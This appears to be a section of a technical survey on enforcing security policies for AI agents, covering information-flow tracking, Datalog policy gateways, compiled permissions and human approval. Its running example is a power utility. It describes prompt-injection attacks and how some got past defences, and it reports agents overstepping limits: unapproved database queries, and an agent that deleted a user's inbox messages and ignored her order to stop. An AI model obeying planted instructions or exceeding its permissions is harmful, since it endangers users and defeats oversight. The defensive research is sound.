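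CaMeL also has practical drawbacks. *ToolFence* (2026) ran it on AgentDojo and found it significantly slower than defences that only change the prompt or filter the text. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) notes that Python's flexible types and error handling make it difficult to prove in advance where information will flow. A plan fixed in advance is also awkward for open-ended work such as tracing a fault, where each measurement determines what to check next.

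When several agents work together, one agent's output becomes another's input. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) examines attacks in which an instruction planted in a database passes from one agent to the next. Catching these attacks requires labels that follow the data between agents.

### FORGE's rules

Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, present FORGE, which leaves the agents' design alone and keeps a shared record of what they do. Its policies are written in Datalog, a language originally developed for querying databases. A Datalog rule derives a new fact from existing ones. The symbol ":-" means "if", and a comma means "and". The utility could write:

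```
HasSecret(e) :- AssessmentRead(e).
HasSecret(e) :- DependsOn(e, d), HasSecret(d).
Deny(a)      :- MessageTo(a, "contractor"), HasSecret(a).
```

The first rule marks the event in which an agent receives the assessment. The second marks any event that depends on a marked event. The third blocks any marked message to the contractor. FORGE's own example is more lenient because it blocks an external message only if the message depends on both sensitive data and untrusted text.

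The second rule is recursive, which means that it uses HasSecret to define HasSecret. Suppose the numbers reach the contractor through two agents:

1. The maintenance agent receives the assessment.
2. It writes a repair summary and sends it to the second agent.
3. The second agent writes a work schedule from the summary.
4. The second agent proposes to send the schedule to the contractor.

FORGE marks event 1 using the first rule, marks events 2, 3 and 4 by applying the second rule repeatedly, and then refuses the message under the third. Without recursion, the utility would need a separate rule for each chain length, and any chain longer than those rules covered would be allowed through. The recursive evaluation always finishes, because Datalog reaches a single result on any finite set of facts.

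As in Cedar, a "deny" overrides any "allow", but if the rules produce neither, the utility chooses the default. Rules can also refer to the authenticated identity and role of whoever the agent works for, so a policy can combine rules about the origin of data with limits on delegation.

### How FORGE tracks dependencies

The DependsOn facts come from an event graph, in which each message, tool call and tool result is a node. An arrow connects an event to any later event that it may have influenced. FORGE adds the arrows by intercepting the points at which agents call models and tools:

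- A model's response depends on every message in the history that the model received.
- A tool's result depends on the call that produced it.
- A message that one agent passes on depends on the message it received.

When an agent proposes a command, FORGE waits until the graph contains every event that led to it, then evaluates the rules. Earlier events that did not lead to the command don't affect the result. For example, a third agent that has been reading telemetry while the other two discussed the assessment may still message the contractor if it has received nothing from them.

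The graph also supports rules about order. In one case study, a coding agent may publish its code only if the code has passed a security scan since the last edit. The agent wrote a search feature that passed its tests but let attackers run their own database queries. FORGE blocked the attempt to publish, the scan that followed found the flaw, and the agent fixed it and published the code. At the utility, the same kind of rule could require the operator to approve a switching order after the last change to its text.

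Like any gateway, FORGE can stop only the commands that pass through it. Its guarantee also requires the recorded facts to be accurate and complete. FORGE can block too much if the record includes an unnecessary arrow, and it can't apply the policy to a dependency whose arrow is missing.

### What FORGE's tests found

Palumbo and colleagues used AgentDojo to compare two policies under otherwise equal conditions. The first, from another research system called FIDES, refuses any consequential command once the agent's context contains untrusted text. It also restricts who may receive confidential data. The second, their own provenance policy, checks a command's individual arguments. Even after the agent has read untrusted text, this policy allows a command if the user asked for that kind of effect and the recipient or target came from the user or a trusted record.

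The agent ran on a gpt-4o model from August 2024. All the configurations below repeated the user's request to the model after each batch of tool results, which is itself a simple defence. The table counts an attack as successful only if it had an actual effect.

| | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed under attack | Attack success | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated request only | 83.7% | 72.5% | 14.1% | 5.93 s |
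| List of allowed tools | 73.4% | 69.5% | 3.1% | 6.40 s |
| FIDES policy in FORGE | 33.2% | 34.4% | 0.3% | 10.18 s |
| Provenance policy in FORGE | 62.5% | 63.8% | 0.2% | 7.70 s |

The two FORGE policies are about equally secure, since their 0.1-point difference is within the variation between runs, but the provenance policy completes nearly twice as many tasks. The comparison may be somewhat unfair to FIDES, because the test used only its policy and FIDES also hides some tool results from its planner. The simple list of allowed tools completes more tasks than either policy. The utility might reasonably accept the list's 3.1% for drafting switching orders, but hardly for operating breakers.

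Neither these figures nor CaMeL's results on planted data can be compared with PFI's, because Kim and colleagues changed AgentDojo's tasks, added attacks and counted alerts as successes for the defence.

In all the attacks that still succeeded, planted instructions led the agent to recommend a particular hotel in its final answer, without calling any tool. FORGE didn't check final answers in this test, whereas PFI alerts the user to untrusted data in them. If the utility's operator acts on what the agent writes, the gateway should treat the agent's replies to her as messages and check them too.

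FORGE had smaller drawbacks in a test without attackers. The researchers translated an airline's and a shop's rules into Datalog and ran three newer models, Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, on τ²-Bench, which simulates customer service. With FORGE, average task success rose from 74.7% to 81.5% for the airline and from 86.3% to 87.4% for the shop, although Gemini did slightly worse in both. When FORGE refused a command, it gave the agent the reason, and the agent often corrected the mistake. Airline tasks took 70.7 seconds on average with FORGE and 67.1 without it.

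A third test involved five agents that together assess the side effects of drugs. In each session, the agents needed a supervisor's approval before querying a US Food and Drug Administration database. Without FORGE, they made 40 unapproved queries in 15 trials. With it, they made none and still answered every question correctly. The test shows that FORGE can track approvals across agents, but nobody was trying to get around it.

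### When everything becomes untrusted

Agents are useful largely because they can read emails, reports and web pages, most of which are untrusted. If one untrusted sentence marks everything the agent does afterwards as untrusted, the policy will soon block most useful work. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026), a survey, calls this label creep. For example, under the FIDES policy, the agent completed only a third of its tasks even when nobody attacked it.

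One reply is to apply the labels more precisely. PFI and CaMeL give each value its own label and keep untrusted text out of the main model's context. FORGE's provenance policy lets it in but checks where each important argument came from. *Agent libOS* (2026) describes a method that identifies which inputs influenced an output and regenerates the output from a smaller context. On Monday, the utility's agent could write its answer about tree trimming from the calendar alone, so the answer would carry no labels from the assessment.

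More precise labels reduce the problem but do not remove it. The agent with the provenance policy still completed 21 percentage points fewer tasks than the agent with only the repeated request. Some tasks are also unsafe however the data is labeled. If the operator asks the agent to do whatever the contractor's report recommends, the contractor's text has to control the agent's commands.

### Exceptions and their mistakes

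For such cases a policy needs controlled exceptions. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) distinguishes declassification, which releases specified sensitive information, from endorsement, which lets the system treat selected untrusted data as trusted for a defined purpose. PFI's approval step is an endorsement by the user.

At the utility, the contractor must eventually learn which locks to repair, even though that information comes from the assessment. *Agent libOS* notes that researchers classify release rules by what they release, who may release it, and where and when it may be released. Once the security manager has signed the work order, the utility's rule could let her release one substation number and a repair date through a fixed work notice. Everything else in the assessment would keep its label.

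A mistake in an exception can undo the protection. In an example from FORGE's provenance policy, a user asks an agent to delete the largest file. The user hasn't named the file, so the policy finds the largest one in the list that the tool returned and permits its deletion. This rule alone could permit the wrong deletion in two ways. After deleting the file, the agent could read the list again and delete the next largest file. An attacker could also get the agent to run a search that returns only one file, which would then count as the largest. Palumbo and colleagues prevented both with a second rule, which refuses the deletion if a different file is the largest in any list the agent has seen.

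The policy also could not evaluate a request for the best-rated hotel below a certain price. In three attacked runs without the repeated request, the agent booked the most expensive hotel in Paris instead, and the policy allowed the booking.

*The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) includes a formal rule that an endorsement removes no label if untrusted data determined whether the program reached it. Suppose the agent's program endorses a breaker number only if the contractor's report contains the word "approved". An attacker could add that word, but the number would remain untrusted. Endorsement also can't make secret data readable, so endorsing data by mistake doesn't leak it.

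These rules make exceptions safer, but they can't determine whether the utility should release a particular fact. Someone still has to decide that for each exception, and each exception adds a rule that could be wrong.

### Influence inside the model

A monitor outside the model can record the model's inputs and outputs, but not which input words led to a particular command. PFI therefore treats everything the untrusted agent has read as contributing to its answer, and FORGE treats a model's message as depending on its whole history. As long as the record is complete, both include every real influence, but they also include a lot of text that had none.

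FORGE's provenance policy gives up some of this caution so that the agent can complete more tasks, which leaves room for an attack. Suppose the operator tells the agent to open breaker 12 and leave breaker 14 closed, but planted text in the contractor's report leads the agent to open breaker 14. As Palumbo and colleagues state the rules, the policy would permit the command, because the operator's request mentions breaker 14 and asks for a breaker to be opened. A fixed rule about the state of the line would be a better safeguard here.

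Another approach is to estimate the influence itself. In *Ghost in the Agent*, Cai and Wen (2026) present NeuroTaint, which looks for untrusted data that a model has reworded, that swayed one of its decisions or that came back from its memory in a later session. On their own benchmark of 400 scenarios, it detected such flows substantially better than FIDES. But NeuroTaint works offline, so it can help the utility investigate a breaker operation but not stop one. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* discusses labels that express how much information an output carries about an input. To use them, the utility would have to decide how much the contractor's report may influence a command to a breaker.

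Memory that persists between runs creates a problem even for simple labels. On Tuesday the agent might copy the numbers of the vulnerable substations into a draft order. When a new run starts on Wednesday, the automaton is back in the state "unread", so nothing stops the agent from reading the draft and sending the numbers to the contractor. To prevent this, the utility has to store the labels with the draft, where the agent can't change them, and restore them whenever an agent reads the draft.

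## Why the right permissions are hard to write down

The controls described so far enforce whatever rules the utility writes, including wrong ones. In NIST's February 2026 concept paper, Booth and colleagues leave open how to establish least privilege for an agent whose actions nobody can fully predict at deployment. This problem arises whenever the agent traces a fault, because the utility has to write permissions for commands it hasn't foreseen.

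### Over-grant and under-grant

For any task, some commands are needed, some are permitted and some are harmful. A policy can go wrong in two ways:

over-grant = permitted commands that the task does not need

under-grant = needed commands that the policy does not permit

Under least privilege both sets are empty, so the permitted commands are exactly the needed ones. On the night of the outage, the utility's policy might fall short of this as follows:

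| Command | Needed | Permitted | Harmful | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open breaker 12 | yes | yes | no | correct |
| Read last year's telemetry | no | yes | no | harmless over-grant |
| Open breaker 14 | no | yes | yes | harmful over-grant |
| Notify the contractor that the line is isolated | yes | no | no | under-grant |

A policy that grants only the permissions a task needs can still permit harm. Suppose the task requires the agent to open breaker 12, which would black out the district if the parallel line had failed an hour earlier. Without information about that line, the policy can't allow the safe opening without also allowing the dangerous one. The utility can add a condition on the line's status, but only if someone thinks of it and the gateway can obtain the reading.

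### What a few wrongful denials cost

Suppose a policy wrongly denies 2% of legitimate calls, and each denial is independent of the others. A task of n calls then avoids every wrongful denial with probability

(1 − 0.02)ⁿ

If its errors are independent, a policy that correctly allows 98 of every 100 legitimate calls will interfere with almost half of tasks that need 30 calls. The chance that it allows all 30 is 0.98³⁰, or about 55%.

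| Legitimate calls wrongly denied | 10-call task unaffected | 30-call task unaffected | 100-call task unaffected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 82% | 55% | 13% |
| 0.5% | 95% | 86% | 61% |
| 0.1% | 99% | 97% | 90% |

An affected task doesn't always fail, because the agent may find another permitted way to finish it. Wrongful denials are also rarely independent. A rule that omits substation 7 denies every call about it and none about the others. The same 2% is then concentrated in a few tasks, which fail every time, while the rest run normally.

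In either case somebody complains, but nobody complains about an overly broad permission until it causes harm. People who report a missing permission want it that day, and the quickest fix is often to grant broad access. In the joint guidance's procurement scenario, the organization gave its agent wide access "to reduce friction". Mondl, Maisel and Brock (2026) warn in *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* that overly narrow policies lead developers to switch off protection entirely.

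Existing access systems make it easy to grant broad permissions. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) gives the example of an agent connected to GitHub, a service for storing and sharing code, through one common type of access token. That token gives the agent roughly 40 tools, including 16 that can make changes, and they work in any repository open to the user. A task that concerns one repository needs very little of this access.

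### Where written rules fail

Written rules are often vague. The airline policy in τ²-Bench tells the agent to obtain the customer's explicit confirmation before changing a booking. A single "yes" to three announced changes could approve all three or only the first. Yu, Kim and Choi (2026), whose system *NOMOS* turns written policies into rules for tool calls, counted violations under both readings in the same recorded conversations. Without enforcement, 66.3% of the agent's changes broke the policy if each change needed its own "yes", and 36.8% did if one "yes" covered the batch. At the utility, the rule "the operator must approve breaker operations" doesn't specify whether one approval covers a switching order with six operations or each operation needs its own.

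Other rules depend on facts that the software can't observe. A banking policy in the same study allows payments only to known counterparties. NOMOS treats a recipient as known if the user named it or if it appears in the account's transaction history. In 8 of 288 attacked runs, the rule let the agent make an attacker's payment because the recipient was already in the history. It also blocked payment of a genuine bill because the account number appeared only in the bill itself. Yu and colleagues add that an attacker might become "known" by first paying money into the account, but they did not test this.

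"Emergency" is even harder to define. If the utility's policy lets the agent open a breaker without approval in an emergency, there must be a way to determine when one exists. If this is left to the agent's model, an attacker may be able to get the breaker opened by planting a sentence about an injured worker in the model's input. The utility could define an emergency as an alarm from its protective equipment, but then a fire reported by telephone would not count.

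Exceptions are often in a different part of the document from the rule they modify. The airline's policy states that "Basic economy flights cannot be modified", but another clause lets passengers upgrade their cabin while keeping their flights. NOMOS compiled the first sentence into a rule that also blocked these upgrades. The researchers' own hand-written rule made the same mistake, so comparing the two did not reveal it. They found the mistake when they had a second model judge individual refusals and checked the model's objections against the transcripts.

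Rules from different owners can also conflict. Suppose the utility's safety department lets the agent open a breaker only after the contractor has acknowledged a notice, and the control room lets the agent send that notice only after the breaker is open. Each rule makes sense alone, but together they prevent the work from starting. Yu and colleagues report that NOMOS would load such a pair without reporting the conflict, because its check examines one rule at a time. If one owner permits a command that another forbids, Cedar refuses it, even if the owners would have agreed to allow it. *AutoCedar* (Vatsa, Shome and colleagues, 2026), a system that writes Cedar policies from written requirements, returns such conflicts to a reviewer before it creates any policy.

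Booth and colleagues ask whether policies can change when an agent gains tools, and how to judge the sensitivity of data that the agent combines from several sources. Under default deny, a new tool stays blocked until someone classifies it, which takes time if an agent can discover tools while it runs. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested how well Claude Sonnet 5 sorts tools into categories such as "send" or "delete" from their names, descriptions and schemas. When Yan simulated a ban on each category, relying on the model's labels failed to block 14% of the tools that belonged to the banned category. When the model repeatedly classified ten deliberately difficult tools, it gave five of them different action labels from one run to another.

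A correct permission can also become wrong over time. If the utility rebuilds a substation and renumbers its equipment, "breaker 12" may now supply a hospital, and the old rule will still permit the agent to open it. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that outdated lists can give agents access to commands beyond their intended privileges. In their procurement scenario, other agents gradually came to rely on the procurement agent's outputs, so its permissions mattered more even though nobody had changed them.

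An expiry date forces someone to look at a permission again. In Yu and colleagues' NOMOS, an approval expires after a single attempt. When a booking failed because of a formatting error, the gate blocked the agent's silent retry. This is inconvenient, but the retry might have differed from what the customer approved.

### Rules written by experts

An engineer who knows the grid can write the rules herself. She understands their purpose, so the rules stay closer to what was intended. The main drawback is the time this takes, which limits how much of the policy she covers. Mondl and colleagues report that Hong and colleagues had a policy of 88 rules for an agent that handles medical records, and wrote enforceable versions of 23. Violations of those 23 fell to zero, but compliance with the other 65 still depended on the agent.

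Experts also make mistakes that are hard to find. Yu and colleagues wrote 16 rules for the airline and nine for the shop in τ²-Bench, and used them to count violations. To audit the rules, they asked another model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to judge 160 of the agent's changes. It agreed with the rules only about half the time. The researchers then examined 77 disagreements over the clauses that the rules covered:

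- 43 depended on how to interpret the confirmation clause.
- 30 were factual errors by the model, which the transcripts settled.
- 3 were real gaps in the expert rules.
- 1 remained unresolved.

The three seemingly minor gaps concerned refunds to the wrong card and exchanges of an item for itself. When the researchers added two rules to close them, the measured violation rate for the shop with NOMOS in place rose from 3.3% to 6.9%. An expert's rules therefore need a second reviewer, and models cannot yet do that job reliably.

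### Rules compiled from a written policy

Many organizations already have written procedures, so a model could translate them. NOMOS does this in four passes:

1. Software splits the policy into clauses.
2. A model translates each clause into candidate rules, using conditions from a fixed list that a person has prepared. It does this five times, and the compiler keeps only the rules that a majority of the attempts produced.
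3. Software checks whether each candidate can work with the available tools, and repairs or rejects those that can't.
4. Software writes out the remaining rules, each with the clause it came from.

The third pass found many faults. For example, the shop's policy requires the agent to authenticate customers at the start of a conversation. The model turned this into a rule that blocked every tool until authentication, including the two tools that perform it. Under that rule, the agent could never have authenticated a customer, so every tool would have stayed blocked.

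| Fault in a candidate rule | Airline | Shop |
|---|---|---|
| Blocks the tool that would satisfy its own condition | 0 | 4 |
| Demands confirmation for tools that only read | 5 | 0 |
| Depends on an argument that the tool doesn't have | 8 | 1 |
| Has a condition that nothing in the system can satisfy | 5 | 0 |
| Covers all tools and can't be narrowed | 11 | 2 |
| **Candidates with a fault** | **29 of 79** | **7 of 53** |

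After the compiler merged duplicates, 10 airline rules and 5 shop rules remained. In a separate test without the checks or the vote, 8 of 14 airline rules and 3 of 5 shop rules could not have worked. A more capable model still produced an airline rule that would have refused every call.

None of these checks can show whether a rule has the same meaning as the clause. A telecom company's policy required the agent to "always check that the bill is overdue before sending a payment request". The model produced a rule that forbade payment requests while a bill was overdue, which is the only time they make sense. The rule passed every structural check, but Yu and colleagues caught the error by replaying old conversations. The rule would have blocked 47 of the 49 payment requests made in successful runs.

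Replay of this kind reveals rules that are too strict, but not ones that are too permissive. In a travel test, the policy allowed only calendar entries whose title and participants the user had requested. The compiled rule checked only that the user had asked for some change, so it let an attacker's entry through.

With the compiled rules in force, the share of the airline agent's changes that broke the policy fell from 66.3% to 2.6%. The share of tasks it completed rose from 39.2% to 47.6%, although with only one trial per task, a gain of this size could be due to chance. When the researchers required success in two, three or four trials of the same task, the improvement was statistically significant. Blocking forbidden changes helped because they had been making the final bookings wrong. At the shop, violations fell from 30.8% to 6.9% with no significant change in completed tasks.

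The compiled airline rules did at least as well as the hand-written ones, under which the agent completed 42.8% of tasks. But the compiler extracted candidate rules from only six of the eight airline policy sections and eight of the twelve shop sections, and nothing enforces a clause it misses. Yu and colleagues work for the company that owns NOMOS. The company has not released NOMOS, but the researchers published every rule it enforced.

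Related systems check the translation differently. In the system by Zwerdling and colleagues, as Yu and colleagues describe it, a model writes guard code for each tool and rewrites it until it passes a set of tests. The tests come from examples that a model also generated, so the same misunderstanding could affect both the code and the tests. VeriGuard proves that its policy code satisfies a formal contract, but someone has to write a contract for each policy. Mondl and colleagues use Gemini 3 Pro to write Cedar rules, and Cedar's own tools check them for errors, contradictions and rules with no effect. A second model then makes the final judgment on whether the rules match the original text, so the utility would still want someone who knows the grid to read them.

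### What a proof establishes

AutoCedar comes closest to a proof that a compiled policy is correct. A reviewer, who can be a person or a model, approves one small condition at a time beside the sentence it came from. From these conditions the software calculates a floor, the requests that the policy must allow, and a ceiling, the most that it may allow. A model then writes the policy, and a solver checks that

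floor ⊆ allowed(policy) ⊆ ceiling

The check covers every request the schema can describe, not just a sample of tests. If it fails, the solver usually returns a specific request that the policy handles wrongly, and the software prompts the model to tighten or loosen the rules.

Vatsa and colleagues tested AutoCedar on 200 requirements for which they already had a correct policy. AutoCedar's policy allowed exactly the right requests in 178 cases, compared with 132 when the same model wrote the policy directly. AutoCedar finished 197 cases, and all 197 policies passed their proofs, so 19 of the proved policies were wrong. The proofs were sound, but they checked those 19 policies against a mistaken floor or ceiling. In 16 of the 19, the floor included requests that the policy should have refused, so the policy allowed too much. In two, the ceiling excluded requests that the policy should have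 allowed, and in one both were wrong.

The schema can be wrong too. In the AutoCedar paper's example, a musician lets her band members download her new album. If the schema records only that a user has the role "band member", the members of any band can download it. Vatsa and colleagues point out that no later check can detect this error, because every later check uses the schema's vocabulary.

Suppose the utility wants the agent to open a breaker only when no important customer depends on it, and an engineer writes this as a load below one megawatt. A solver can prove that the policy lets the agent open the breaker if and only if the recorded load is below that limit. But the policy would still let the agent cut power to a clinic that draws 0.4 megawatts. The proof also assumes that the recorded load is accurate when the gateway uses it.

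The solver returns an answer for the Cedar rules it supports, so the undecidability result about leaking rights is not the obstacle here. The utility lacks a formal statement of what it wants, and someone who knows what it wants has to supply or approve one. Approving small conditions may be easier than reviewing a whole policy, but there is little evidence for this. Fourteen people preferred AutoCedar's policies to directly generated ones in 82 of 98 answers, but they did not act as reviewers themselves.

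### Permissions written for each task

A model can write permissions for each task an agent receives, so that one policy doesn't have to cover all of the agent's work. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) argues that companies settled for broad roles because nobody could rewrite an employee's permissions for every task. An agent's task arrives as text, so software can calculate the permissions when it assigns the work. The agent never receives credentials outside those permissions, so it can't misuse them, however clever it is. But this moves the risk to whatever calculates the permissions.

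A task's text often leaves out the information the policy most needs. Yu and colleagues reran Progent, which generates its policy from the user's request, on AgentDojo's banking tasks and compared it with NOMOS. The open-weight model gemma-4-26B acted as the agent throughout and wrote Progent's policies.

| | Attack success | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
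| No policy | 46.5% | 79.2% | 64.9% |
| Progent, policy written per task | 5.6% | 62.5% | 52.1% |
| NOMOS, fixed policy | 0.0% | 70.8% | 67.4% |

Twelve of the 16 attacks that got past Progent occurred in two tasks where the user asked the agent to pay a bill without naming the recipient's account. A policy written from such a request can't specify the recipient, so Progent also accepted the attacker's account number. NOMOS blocked payments to the attacker in both tasks, but in one it also blocked the genuine payment. When there was no attack, the two systems differed by 8.3 points, which is not statistically significant with only 16 tasks. NOMOS also had an advantage because Yu and colleagues wrote its banking policy themselves and revised it after seeing how it affected ordinary tasks.

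When a model writes the permissions, it can withhold access that a task needs or grant access that it does not. *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (2026) summarizes research in which leading models made both errors. It also describes an evaluation of ten models across three domains that found substantial over-privilege, with more errors when requests were incomplete or stressed convenience. This appears to be *FORTIS* (2026), a benchmark whose ten models include GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. In one of its two tests, the model chooses a skill, a packaged set of instructions for a type of task, from short descriptions. In the other, it has an assigned skill and sees all the tools in the domain. The prompts in both tests neither label the privileges nor ask for the least powerful option, so a model might do better when a developer explicitly tells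 it to minimize access.

Someone also has to review each task's policy, and there may be hundreds of tasks a day. If the user reviews them all, she gains little over approving the commands one by one. A reasonable compromise is for the utility to review a fixed upper limit on permissions once, like the data owner's limit in Out-of-Band Policy Enforcement. The model can then only narrow those permissions for each task.

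### Rules written by users

An agent's users might write its rules themselves, since they know what they want it to do. Yan tested this with 113 people from outside the software industry, who each supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Eleven of the actions were necessary for the assigned work, and seven, such as reading bank transactions or buying a lounge pass, went beyond it. One group approved or refused every action. For a second group, a model let some actions through and referred the others to the participant. The third group wrote a rule in advance ("allow", "ask" or "never") for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private information.

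| | Actions beyond the task blocked | Questions per person |
|---|---|---|
| Approve every action | 59.6% | 18.0 |
| Model refers some actions | 53.9% | 10.0 |
| Rules written in advance | 39.6% | 10.9 |

The people who wrote rules blocked the least, although the difference from the second group was no longer statistically reliable after correction for multiple comparisons. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "allow" for ten, which postponed most decisions until the action came up. This was a scripted simulation with no real money or messages, and Yan later recruited extra participants only for the rule-writing group, so the comparison is not fully randomized. It still suggests that people find it hard to commit to a rule before they see a case, though engineers who write rules for a living may be more decisive.

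Software might instead learn the rules from people's past choices. *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (2025) presents a model that predicts whether a user will grant an agent access to data. It was right 66.9% of the time with no history for that user, and 94.4% of the time on the predictions it was most confident about. But the study found that users still grant more access than necessary, so a model that accurately predicts their choices will also reproduce their excessive grants.

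### How to score a policy

These studies measure different things, which makes their results hard to compare. A useful evaluation should report at least three rates:

- **Harmful permits:** the share of attempted harmful commands that the policy permits.
- **Wrongful denials:** the share of attempted legitimate commands that it denies.
- **Completed tasks:** the share of tasks that the agent finishes, both with and without an attack.

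A policy that blocks everything does well if judged by the first rate alone. Mondl and colleagues replayed recorded runs of a medical-records agent through their generated policy and reported how many it blocked. In the runs on ordinary tasks with the benchmark's standard tools, it blocked all 89 that tried to change a record. Many of those changes may have broken the written policy, for instance by skipping a required confirmation. But a single rule forbidding all changes would have scored the same, and the researchers did not measure how much useful work the agent could still do. Their generated rules also decided what counted as a violation, so a mistaken rule would not show up in the score. Yu and colleagues avoided this problem by counting violations with a separate set of hand-written rules.

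NOMOS's results on all four AgentDojo suites show why the third rate matters. The attack measure here, the share of attacks that reach their goal, is related but not identical to the first rate.

| Suite | Attack success, no rules | Attack success, NOMOS | Tasks completed, no rules | Tasks completed, NOMOS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 46.5% | 0.0% | 79.2% | 70.8% |
| Travel | 10.0% | 3.6% | 75.0% | 70.0% |
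| Office work | 7.3% | 0.0% | 87.5% | 65.0% |
| Slack | 70.5% | 0.0% | 90.5% | 14.3% |

The Slack policy blocked every attack, but it also blocked nearly all of the legitimate work. Yu and colleagues explain that ordinary Slack tasks often require the agent to open a link or write to a channel that it found in a message, which is also what the attacks try to make it do. A rule that accepts only targets named by the user therefore blocks ordinary tasks along with the attacks.

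Completion rates can also mislead, because an agent may finish a task by breaking the rules. Yu and colleagues therefore also counted safe completions, in which the agent broke no rules. At the shop, ordinary completion fell slightly with NOMOS, from 52.4% to 50.2%, but safe completion rose from 41.0% to 47.8%. Most of that gain disappears if someone reads the written policy as letting one confirmation cover several changes.

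An average error rate also hides errors on the commands that matter most. Wrongly permitting one command in a thousand is an excellent rate for commands that read telemetry, but an alarming one for commands that energize a line under repair. The utility should therefore score breaker operations separately and examine each harmful permit. It should also be cautious when tests find no harmful permits, because after 300 independent tests the true rate could still be as high as 1%, and an attacker will look for the cases the tests missed.

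The answer "ask" needs to be counted separately. A policy that always asks permits no harmful command by itself and denies no legitimate one, but its safety depends entirely on the person who decides. In Yan's study, the rules referred 199 actions beyond the assigned task to the participants, who approved 133.

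## When the rule sends the decision to a person

When the policy returns "ask", the gateway holds the command until an authorized person approves it, and drops it if she refuses or the time limit passes. For each rule that returns "ask", the utility has to decide who may approve, what she sees and how long the gateway waits. The approval must cover the exact request. Otherwise, an agent could get approval to open breaker 12 and use it to open breaker 14. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a gate that ties each approval to the arguments the reviewer saw. The approver must also have the right to open the breaker herself, or the contractor could approve his own request.

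Telling an agent to ask before acting is no substitute for a rule that sends the decision to a person. Yan recounts how a safety researcher told an open-source agent to "confirm before acting", but it began deleting messages from her real inbox anyway and didn't stop when she told it to.

People can check an agent's work at three points:

| | What the person judges | What she can prevent | Main cost |
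|---|---|---|---|
| Approval of one command | A single call and its arguments | That call | An interruption for each call |
| Approval of a plan | A series of calls, before any of them runs | The whole series | Longer reading, and a new decision if the plan changes |
| Review afterwards | The record of what happened | Only a repetition | Any harm has already happened |

### Which commands need approval

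The best argument for approval is that a person may know something the policy doesn't take into account. The operator may have heard by telephone that a hospital is down to its last supply line, or may see that a vaguely worded rule doesn't fit the case.

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend that organizations classify an agent's actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility, and require approval before high-impact actions. Their examples include system resets, outgoing network traffic and the deletion of critical records. They give no formula for combining the three criteria, but the utility might apply them like this:

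| Command | Impact of a mistake | Likelihood | Can staff undo it? | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read telemetry | Low | Low | Nothing to undo | permit |
| Save a draft order | Low, because the operator reads it | Moderate | Yes | permit |
| Open breaker 12 | A district may lose power | Low | The opening, but not its effects | ask |
| Tell the contractor that the line is isolated | A crew may touch a live line | Low | No | ask |
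| Close breaker 12 with a crew on the line | Deaths | Low | No | deny |

Reversibility is easy to misjudge. Staff can close breaker 12 a minute after the agent opens it, but that won't undo a crash at a junction where the traffic lights went out. Likelihood is a poor guide when an attacker may choose the rare case on purpose. Approval is the wrong control for the command in the last row, because no legitimate task needs it and one careless approval could kill someone.

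The joint guidance says that system designers or operators, not the agent, must decide when an action needs approval. Planted text could also mislead the agent about whether approval is needed.

### Consent fatigue and the workload

NIST warns in its August 2026 post, *Back to the Future*, that relying too heavily on approval causes consent fatigue. It compares the problem to attacks in which criminals send someone login notifications until she approves one without thinking. Agents that ask too often also train people to click "allow" just to keep the work moving. The log then shows approval from someone who never really considered the request, which undermines the accountability that approval should provide. NIST adds that agents that can ask people for input may also ask for their passwords.

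The number of requests grows quickly. Suppose the utility runs 50 agents that each make 200 calls a day, and the policy refers 3% of the calls to a person:

50 × 200 × 0.03 = 300 requests a day

300 × 2 minutes = 600 minutes = 10 hours

At two minutes each, a reviewer who does nothing else for eight hours can handle 240 of the 300 daily requests. She can answer the other 60 only by deciding faster. In Hossain and colleagues' study, people who saw an ordinary approval prompt took a median of 16 seconds per request, which would clear all 300 in about 80 minutes, but they approved 55% of the unsafe requests.

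Harmful requests are also likely to be rare. If only one of the 300 daily requests is harmful, a reviewer who approves them all is right 299 times, and nothing in her usual work shows her that she has stopped reading them.

### What reviewers catch

There is little direct evidence on how well people review agents' commands. The available studies mostly involve programmers and volunteers, and none tested control-room staff.

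The largest set of figures comes from Anthropic, which develops the coding agent Claude Code. Its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of the agent's permission prompts. An earlier post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, put the figure at 93%. A high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness, since most prompts probably concern harmless commands. Anthropic therefore had a research vendor hire 1,053 paid testers and replaced one prompt in each session with one for a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

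Anthropic compared the testers with auto mode, in which a second model reviews commands in place of the user. That model blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, and the testers stopped only six that it missed. However, Anthropic published these results to explain why it was making auto mode the default, and the testers worked in a test environment, where people might take less care than with their own projects. In the earlier post, the reviewing model let through 17% of 52 real actions that went beyond what the user had authorized. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves, and a breaker operation carries at least as much risk.

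Some people avoid the prompts altogether. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and finds that gaps in user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports, users had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the prompt showed a command, such as one to run a setup script, but not what it would do to the files. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) finds that users of commercial agents often have to choose between frequent prompts and an automated reviewer they can barely inspect or control.

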